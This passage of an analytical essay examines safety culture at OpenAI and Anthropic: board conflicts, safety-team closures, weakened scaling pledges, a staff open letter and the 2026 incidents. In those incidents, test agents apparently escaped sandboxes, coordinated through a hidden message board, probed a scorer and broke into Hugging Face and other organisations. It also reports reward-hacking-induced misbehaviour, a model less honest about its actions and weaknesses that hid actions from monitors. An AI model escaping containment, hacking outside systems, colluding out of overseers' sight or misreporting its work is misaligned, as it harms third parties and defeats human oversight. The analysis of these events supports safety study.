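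Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, encouraged more commercial work while Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, worried about the company's mission. The nonprofit that governed OpenAI had promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit. The release of GPT-4, a more capable model, in March 2023 also frustrated the alignment team.

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *A tale of two camps* (Goudarzi, 2023) cites Hao and Warzel, who described the dismissal as the end of a power struggle between believers in rapid commercialisation and people who feared that AI could threaten humanity. But in a memo that The Washington Post obtained, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff that the decision had nothing to do with safety practices and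 came from a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board.

These explanations overlap, because a board that worries about safety needs a chief executive who tells it the truth. Doubts about Altman also extended beyond the safety researchers. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, told staff in 2023 that she was not comfortable with him leading the company to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most of what people can.

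More than 500 employees then threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. They included Sutskever, who had helped to dismiss him. The threat is hard to reconcile with a neat split into two camps. But it is weak evidence of what employees thought about risk, because they stood to lose colleagues, projects and the value of their shares if the company collapsed.

Altman returned within days, and new directors, mostly from business and technology, replaced those who had voted against him. The old board had formal power over the chief executive, much as BP's safety managers could oppose the head of a business unit. That power was of little use once the employees and the largest investor could take the company's work elsewhere.

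### Safety teams that OpenAI formed and closed

OpenAI has changed its safety teams often since 2023. The table gives the main changes.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Formed Superalignment, under Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI much more capable than people |
| October 2023 | Formed Preparedness to measure dangerous abilities in new models |
| May 2024 | Dissolved Superalignment and created a board committee on safety and security |
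| September 2024 | Formed Mission Alignment and removed Altman from the board committee |
| October 2024 | Closed AGI Readiness, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI |
| February 2026 | Closed Mission Alignment |

Leike resigned in May 2024, shortly after Sutskever. He wrote publicly that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power for its research. Fortune reported that OpenAI had never given Superalignment the computing power it had promised. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

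Leike's complaint about computing power is the more useful part of his statement because computing power can be measured. Safety and product teams at an AI company compete for time on the same expensive chips. A safety team may lose out even if every manager sincerely supports it, because the harm from delaying a safety experiment is usually less obvious than the harm from delaying a product.

The Information reported that OpenAI had folded Superalignment's researchers into its wider research organisation. Critics took this as a sign that OpenAI was not serious about safety, but others in the industry defended putting safety researchers alongside the people who build the models. The new structure also appeared to give Altman more direct power, and he was one of the four directors on the new safety committee.

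The earlier cases partly support both views. Members of a merged team lose the independence that BP gave its safety managers, but most PG&E field crews hardly noticed the company's separate safety office. A merged team can influence a model during training, whereas a separate one may not see it until shortly before release. Whether anyone can delay a release probably matters more than which team that person belongs to.

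People continued to leave OpenAI. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's claim, made in August 2024, that nearly half the employees who had worked on AGI safety had gone. In 2025 Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, criticised the company's new description of its approach to safety and accused it of "rewriting history" about the cautious release of GPT-2, an early model, in 2019. He thought the company was moving towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025).

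Brundage's criticism, like the argument on the night before Challenger's launch, is about the burden of proof. A safety team that has to prove a model is dangerous will lose most arguments about harms that nobody has yet seen, whereas a product team that has to prove the model is safe will face delays over dangers that turn out to be imaginary. The same evidence can therefore lead to opposite decisions, even if neither team has become more or less careful.

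In April 2026, Tech Brew, summarising an investigation by The New Yorker, wrote that OpenAI had closed most of its safety teams. Several named teams had closed, but that does not mean safety work had stopped. Some of the employees who signed a public letter in July 2026 gave their jobs at OpenAI as safety research, alignment or preparedness, and one was the head of safety. To tell whether the company was doing more or less safety work, an outsider would need to know how many people and how much computing power it assigned to that work each year, not just how many teams had closed.

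### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, so the company is a useful test of whether cautious founders and staff can stay cautious under competition. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tied the precautions for each model to the dangers the model posed. Anthropic pledged to pause training if a model became too dangerous for the safeguards the company had ready.

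In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety plans and reports on risk.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it would not help anyone if the company stopped training models while its competitors continued. This argument is reasonable, because less careful companies may take the customers and researchers of a careful one that stops, and the world might be no safer. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger might rise gradually, with no single moment that raised the alarm. The engineers who came to accept damage to the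 space shuttle's seals also did so gradually, through a series of decisions.

Kaplan's argument works equally well for every other company. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by carrying on whatever the other does, although both would prefer that everyone stopped. Making a pause depend on a lead does not solve this. If a company that is six months ahead pauses while its rivals continue at the same pace, they will catch up after about six months, and the company will then be free to start again however dangerous the models are.

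In June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. This is consistent with its reasons for the rewrite, since it had objected to stopping alone. It also means the company now relies on governments and competitors for a precaution it once promised to take by itself.

OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it said it might relax its safety requirements if another company released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Two companies with different founders and reputations therefore reached much the same position within a year. Competition explains the weaker promises better than the level of danger does. The companies' models had become more capable in the meantime, so the promises should have become stricter if greater danger made people more careful. The teams' daily work may have changed more or less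 than the written policies.

Both companies have also shifted their hiring towards sales. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that sales and related jobs rose over a year from 17 to 31 per cent of Anthropic's open positions and from 18 to 28 per cent of OpenAI's. These figures count vacancies rather than staff, and many of the jobs were for engineers who help customers use AI. But if people in such jobs do care more about growth, Anthropic's workforce may be changing in the same way as OpenAI's did after ChatGPT.

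### Who signed "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked another company, employees of several AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow AI development, but did not yet ask for a slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Fortune (2026) lists Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories, so support for the letter extended well beyond safety teams.

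The published tallies count signatories by employer but not by role. Andrew Trask compared the number of signatures with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn, and Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces Trask's figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
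| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic's employees were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's. They may have been more worried, but their chief executive had also signed, which made it safer for them to sign. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people, so the figures also depend on whom the organisers approached.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the public list of signatories from the day of publication, when it had 1,134 named and anonymous entries, including 330 from OpenAI. The next table sorts OpenAI's signatories by the work their titles mention. The counts are minimums because most people gave no title or only "member of technical staff".

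| Work mentioned in the title | OpenAI signatories, at least |
|---|---|
| Safety, alignment or preparedness | 18 |
| Training models or improving their reasoning | 12 |
| Sales, or installing AI for customers | 7 |
| Building products | 4 |

Staff outside the safety teams were also concerned about the pace of AI. But these numbers do not show which team was most concerned, because nobody outside the companies knows how large each team is. Eighteen signatures would be 18 per cent of a safety team of 100 but 6 per cent of a team of 300. Safety staff may also be more likely to state their function on a letter about safety.

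People who signed did not necessarily agree with one another. One OpenAI employee, Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Another wrote that he was not in favour of stopping and would fight to keep any pause from becoming permanent. The great majority of employees did not sign. They may have disagreed, feared the consequences or never seen the letter.

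### How far departures and leaks can replace a survey

It is not clear that anyone has surveyed the staff of either company by function, as the Baker panel surveyed BP's refineries. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who resigned or spoke to journalists, and they are unlikely to be typical.

Suppose that 30 people in a team of 100 think their company is reckless. In one year 40 per cent of them leave, compared with 10 per cent of their colleagues. Critics then make up 12 of the 19 people who leave, or 63 per cent, about twice their share of the original team. Anyone who listened only to those who left would think the team far more worried than it was. The departures also reduce the critics' share of the team to 18 of the remaining 81 people, or 22 per cent.

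Some of OpenAI's critics, including Leike, joined Anthropic. Moves like this can widen the difference in attitudes between two companies even if neither changes how it treats risk. They can also make safety work appear to produce different attitudes at the two companies, when people have chosen the employer that suits them.

Other pressures keep critics quiet. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns publicly. The Hill reported that six of the signatories remained anonymous. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described most of OpenAI's employees as seemingly content. Public criticism therefore overrepresents the few critics who speak and leaves out those who are afraid to, and it is impossible to tell whether it overstates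 or understates concern among employees as a whole.

Statements by departing staff are much better evidence about particular events than about general attitudes. Leike could know how much computing power his team had received, and OpenAI could have published the figures if he was wrong. He was much less able to judge what product staff thought about safety, because he did not work with most of them.

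## AI companies in 2026: harm caused during testing and training

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and the tests lacked several safeguards that its products had. Anthropic then discovered that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Both companies had aimed most of their precautions at public release, while the work before release was becoming more dangerous. Testers have to switch off some safeguards to find out what a model can do, but much of the difference in safeguards between products and tests was avoidable. Both companies reduced it within weeks.

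### The break-ins

An agent is a model that carries out long tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI gave its agents a set of 898 hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, without access to the internet. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes how some agents found ways to leave messages for one another and get online. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained passwords and copied private code.

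Two employees of METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, and a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so only a small share took part. The attack seems to have grown mainly out of the agents' attempts to learn how the exercises' automatic scorer worked.

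Anthropic disclosed its three cases on 30 July. It explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that they happened in an outside organisation's test environment, which was connected to the internet by mistake. The models had been told they had no internet access, so they may have treated real systems as part of the exercise. In August, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported another case, in which an Anthropic model had deliberately been given internet access and took unauthorised actions. There were similar cases at Google and Meta.

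Companies run these tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release, so the harm came from work meant to improve safety. Neither company names the team in charge. The trouble at OpenAI began before the tests, when agents exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission during training runs in May.

### Safeguards for products and for tests

OpenAI's written rules focused on release. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company required safeguards before it deployed a model of "High" capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous. Only a model of "Critical" capability, which could open new routes to such harm, also needed safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies to models the company has deployed externally, but only "in some cases" to those it uses internally. OpenAI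 based this second document on Californian and European law, so legal duties may have encouraged the emphasis on release.

The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so even the strictest safety check just before release would not have covered it.

The table compares where OpenAI used its main safeguards with what it did in the July tests.

| Safeguard | Where OpenAI normally used it | In the July tests |
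|---|---|---|
| Filters that block dangerous hacking requests | Products | Off, because they would hide what a model could do |
| Detailed instructions to stay within the task | Products | Short, general instructions |
| A second model that checks risky actions first | Codex, its coding product | Not in use |
| Automatic monitoring of a model's written reasoning | Most internal use of coding agents and many training runs | Not in use |
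| A sandbox | Training and testing | In use, but agents got out |

OpenAI had considered danger inside the company, as the fourth row shows, and had tested the sandbox. But in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it acknowledges that it had not extended the safeguards on its released models to all internal tests.

There was a reasonable argument for this. Millions of people can use or misuse a released model, whereas a model in a sealed sandbox can harm nobody outside. But the argument holds only while the sandbox does, and companies repeat these tests so often that even a rare failure becomes likely. Suppose that one run in 10,000 would end in a break-in, and that a company carries out 20,000 independent runs. The probability of at least one break-in is:

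1 − (1 − 0.0001)^20,000 ≈ 0.86

OpenAI later found that giving its agents the instructions and surrounding software used in its products could make them more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems outside the exercise. If each run were 100 times safer, the probability above would fall to about 0.02. The figures of 10,000 and 20,000 are invented. The calculation also assumes that runs are independent, but in July one agent could tell hundreds of others what it had found, which made the weak safeguards more dangerous than the calculation suggests.

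OpenAI also claims that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It tested this by replaying the agents' recorded activity, after improving its monitors with what it had learned from the incident. The result shows that monitoring could have helped, but because of that hindsight it probably overstates how well OpenAI's earlier monitors would have done.

Another gap at Anthropic is evidence that precautions on its products did not automatically cover people working for the company. In May 2025, it added filters to its models to stop people from using them to make biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on conversations with contractors until April 2026.

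### How warnings travelled at OpenAI

People at OpenAI noticed signs of trouble at least three times before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | It saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | On-call response staff | They traced an alert to the hacking tests and advised that stopping was not necessary |
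| 5 July | Incident responders | They found that agents had taken control of a shared service, took it offline and had it rebuilt |
| 7 July | Not stated | OpenAI restarted the tests |
| 17 July | OpenAI | It asked Hugging Face, which had announced a break-in the day before, whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19 and 20 July | Security staff | They investigated a new alert, stopped the tests and connected the agents to the break-in |

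OpenAI therefore took about eight weeks from the first observation to understand what its agents were doing. The problem was mostly poor communication. The leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the message board or why it mattered, even though the on-call staff had linked the June alert to the board eight days earlier. The rebuild accidentally wiped the board, and the agents made another.

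Hacking tests also make warnings hard to recognise. An alert that something is probing a network would alarm staff almost anywhere else in the company, but during a hacking test it can look like a sign that the test is working as planned. The on-call staff in June already had an innocent explanation that was partly correct.

Some of the people responding at OpenAI apparently did not know what the agents had done before, whereas the space shuttle's engineers knew the history of damage and drew the wrong conclusion from it. Better reporting might have helped OpenAI more than it would have helped NASA, since nobody at OpenAI had yet persuaded the whole group that such behaviour was acceptable.

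Staff could stop the work, and did so when they took the shared service offline on 5 July and ended the tests on 19 July. But they had no clear rule about when to stop. OpenAI has since promised to define who can pause a run and who must approve a restart, which suggests that this was unclear before.

The new rule also reverses the burden of proof. After a severe alert, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the activity could apparently continue unless someone showed a need to stop it.

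OpenAI published two accounts of these missed warnings on the same day. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the shorter public post that they "should have". Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) made the stronger claim that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

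### What Anthropic's spring reforms missed

Anthropic began strengthening its defences before any of these incidents became known. In early April 2026 its security team persuaded the company to put other work aside, because its models were becoming more attractive to attackers and its own staff were using far more agents. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left model training temporarily to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set conditions before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

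In April Anthropic also stopped changing its training environments for about a month. A training environment is a task that a model practises on, with tools and a way of scoring success. Staff had been producing new environments faster than the company could check them, and during the freeze staff found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments in use. Anthropic admits that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

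Anthropic said of these reforms, "What this work missed was evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all." The company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but usually it only checked a sample of the records afterwards. In most tests, therefore, nobody at Anthropic could stop a run that was going wrong.

The earliest of the three break-ins happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Casar's office argues that Anthropic's own systems might never have found the incidents. Anthropic has published nothing that rules this out, but it started looking before anyone had accused it.

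The network connection behind the July disclosures was a fault in someone else's environment, so Anthropic maintains that its internal security did not contribute. But Anthropic had supplied models with reduced hacking safeguards, and it concedes that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its checks also failed to predict the models' behaviour, and it later wrote that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe.

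### Pauses and new rules

Both companies stopped work after the incidents. By 25 July OpenAI had halted all training and use of the prototype that had led the attack. It then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on the latest models it meant to release. That pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported. OpenAI acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research. The expanded monitoring alone added about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work being monitored.

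Anthropic paused outside testers' hacking tests of unreleased models and, more briefly, its own hacking tests. It also stopped training in its higher-risk environments for several weeks, even though it had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in February. Anthropic now asks outside testers to seal and check the sandbox, confirm that each exercise has a solution, tell the model what it may attack, and monitor the model throughout.

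Pausing also has safety drawbacks. A company that stops testing for dangerous abilities knows less about its next model, and a halt to research can delay alignment work. OpenAI responded by moving safety and alignment research to its more secure systems first.

The first real test of OpenAI's changes came on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access during training. Monitoring caught the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

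In May, a team noticed the agents' behaviour quickly, but weeks passed before anyone stopped them. In September, OpenAI also noticed the problem quickly, and this time it acted almost at once. However, a model had again got past the barriers around it, so the company had improved its response to escapes more than its ability to prevent them.

Later that month OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes The Wall Street Journal's account. The model had been less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it sometimes acted without asking permission. OpenAI took this precaution at the point of release, where it already had the most practice.

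The next day OpenAI proposed guidelines for making training safer, including safety cases of the kind used for aircraft. The proposal is weaker than a rule that no training run may continue without a safety case. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported that OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and limited the guidelines to reinforcement learning. OpenAI also conceded that it would be hard to make a safety case for an AI model as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power. Even in aviation, a safety case can be worthless if the people preparing it are focused on something else, as happened with the Nimrod's.

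By November OpenAI had gone further. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, use by OpenAI's own employees, and release to others. A model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage. The review before employees use a model fills a gap in the older rules, but it comes after the research stage, where the July attack happened. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring, and it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It also has a central control that can stop a research job's further output within 35 seconds of an order.

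Outsiders have confirmed little of this. In October METR and Redwood Research disclosed several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its products, but that they had not verified this. By then the company had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, so the attack on Hugging Face was one of many cases.

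### Whether the work or its circumstances were to blame

There is a good case for the structural explanation. Testing a weak model with its safeguards off was fairly safe, because the model could not escape from a sandbox or attack anyone if it did. Once agents could do both, the same test became dangerous, even though the budget and managers had not changed. OpenAI admits that it designed the sandbox for the threat as it understood it at the time. Its practices had not kept up with a growing hazard, much as those of PG&E's power-line division had not when the forests dried out.

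But several conditions made the break-ins possible, and the table sorts them by whether the companies could have tested without them.

| Condition | Could the company have tested without it? | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Agents able to hack | No, since the test measures this | Structural, and growing |
| Filters against hacking switched off | No, since they would hide the ability | Structural |
| No live monitoring | Yes, as both companies did soon afterwards | Contingent or inherited |
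| A shared service with a route to the internet | Yes, OpenAI later removed it | Contingent or inherited |
| Exercises that nobody can solve | Mostly, though it can be hard to tell in advance | Partly structural |
| A test environment run by an outside organisation | Yes, though at some cost in independence | Contingent |

Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some exercises might be impossible, so OpenAI could have checked for this before the tests.

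An experiment by Anthropic gives the best evidence that model capability is not the whole explanation. Researchers further trained a model on 80 real training environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating, then placed it in simulated versions of the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other systems. The same model misbehaved less before this extra training. The training probably changed what the model tended to do more than what it could do. If so, the quality of training tasks can determine whether a capable model stays within limits. However, the experiment was a simulation, and Anthropic had an interest in showing that its spring clean-up of those tasks had worked.

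Poor training tasks may in turn come from production pressure. The clearest evidence in either company's account is Anthropic's remark that staff made environments faster than the company could check them. The evidence from OpenAI is weaker. It restarted its tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over a shared service, which looks hasty in retrospect, but it does not explain the timing, and neither company blames competition.

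Outside contractors were involved in Anthropic's three cases, but OpenAI ran its own tests and had the larger incident, so the use of contractors cannot explain every case. It may still make a gap harder to notice, because each side can assume the other is checking.

Despite their differences, both companies ran many tests without live monitoring. This counts against attributing the lack of monitoring to either company's culture. It fits the structural explanation, since both did the same kind of testing with similarly capable models, but it fits competition equally well, since the companies were competing with each other.

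The order of events is somewhat more useful for choosing between the explanations. Anthropic reacted to the growing hazard in April without having had a known accident, which contradicts the simple claim that companies change only after a disaster. But neither company closed the gap in testing until OpenAI's accident became public. Both then moved fast, as PG&E's gas division did after San Bruno, although they still faced competition. Unlike PG&E's electricity division, Anthropic learned quickly from someone else's accident.

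### What remains unknown about culture

These accounts contain much more information about the machines than about the people. They omit whom the team in May told, whether anyone argued for stopping in June, and whether delaying a test would have damaged an employee's career. The published facts fit both a culture in which people were reluctant to raise concerns and one in which they spoke up but had nobody obvious to tell, and the missing details would help to distinguish the two.

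METR's investigation could not settle this because it did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned reforms. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text, although METR said that no unexplained redaction was important to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of its judgements during editing, but it stood by its findings.

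METR has since called for deeper independent investigations of such incidents. The Decoder lists questions such as which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. An inquiry like the Baker panel's at BP would also ask employees whether they could stop a run without fear.

More outsiders now have access, but with limits on this kind of evidence. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models. Mowshowitz reproduces Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Records can often confirm a fact about a training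 run, but they usually cannot confirm that an employee is afraid to speak up.

The available ratings of AI companies' risk culture do not show whether attitudes to risk differ between units of the same company. A December 2025 assessment of 12 companies' safety frameworks gave eight of them 10 per cent or less for risk culture, which is good evidence that most companies had written very little about it. But the assessment graded documents that each covered a whole company, so it could not show whether a company's testers were more or less careful than its product staff. It could also miss good habits that nobody had written down.

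OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework and moving safeguards to earlier stages of development, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A better framework could raise the company's score before anyone knows whether the on-call staff would stop the next test sooner.
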